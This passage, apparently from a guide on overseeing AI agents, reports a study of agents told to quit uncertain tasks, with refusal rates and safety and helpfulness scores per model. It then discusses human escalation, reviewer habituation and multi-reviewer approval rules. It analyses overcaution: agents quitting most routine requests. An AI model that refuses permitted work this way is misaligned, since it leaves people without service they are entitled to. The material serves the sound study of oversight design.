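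Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, measured how refusal affects agents' safety and helpfulness. They gave twelve models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. One set of agents could quit at any time, and another was told to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. A separate model scored every result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

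The orders to quit raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Simply allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model with orders to quit | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
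| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more on ordinary tasks than it did in this study. The researchers chose risky tasks, and most agents scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness on them, so they had little helpfulness to lose by quitting. A support agent that quit 72% of routine requests would be of little use. The study also tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less prompting to quit.

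The agent stays more useful if it can ask a human who has the facts, enough time, and the authority to refuse. For the order history, that person could be a privacy officer who phones the solicitor on a publicly listed number before approving the email.

The way an agent selects questions can mislead the person who answers them. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) gives the example of an airport scanner that mostly refers bags containing pointed but harmless objects. The screener learns to wave such bags through, then does the same with a dangerous one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that people approve more readily after many harmless requests. The support firm could mix some requests from known impostors into the privacy officer's cases so that she regularly sees requests she should refuse.

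Requiring several reviewers reduces the number of bad approvals but can also block more good actions. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Approval rule | Bad actions approved | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14% |

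Requiring all three reviewers to approve the courier contract makes sense if a bad contract would ruin the firm, because refusing a good one would cost far less. The table is too optimistic, since reviewers who read the same summary will tend to miss the same problem. The firm could reduce this risk by having a lawyer check the terms, an accountant check the prices, and a warehouse manager ask the courier's other customers about late parcels.

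Neither a privacy officer nor a panel can help a customer whose heater is already smoking. Experts should write a short reply in advance that tells people to get to safety and call the fire service. Engineers can then test the agent on thousands of invented emergency messages, including some that are badly spelled and some that mention smoke only in the last line of a complaint about delivery. If the agent is unsure whether a message describes a fire, it should send the reply anyway, because if the warning turns out to be needless, the firm only has to apologize.
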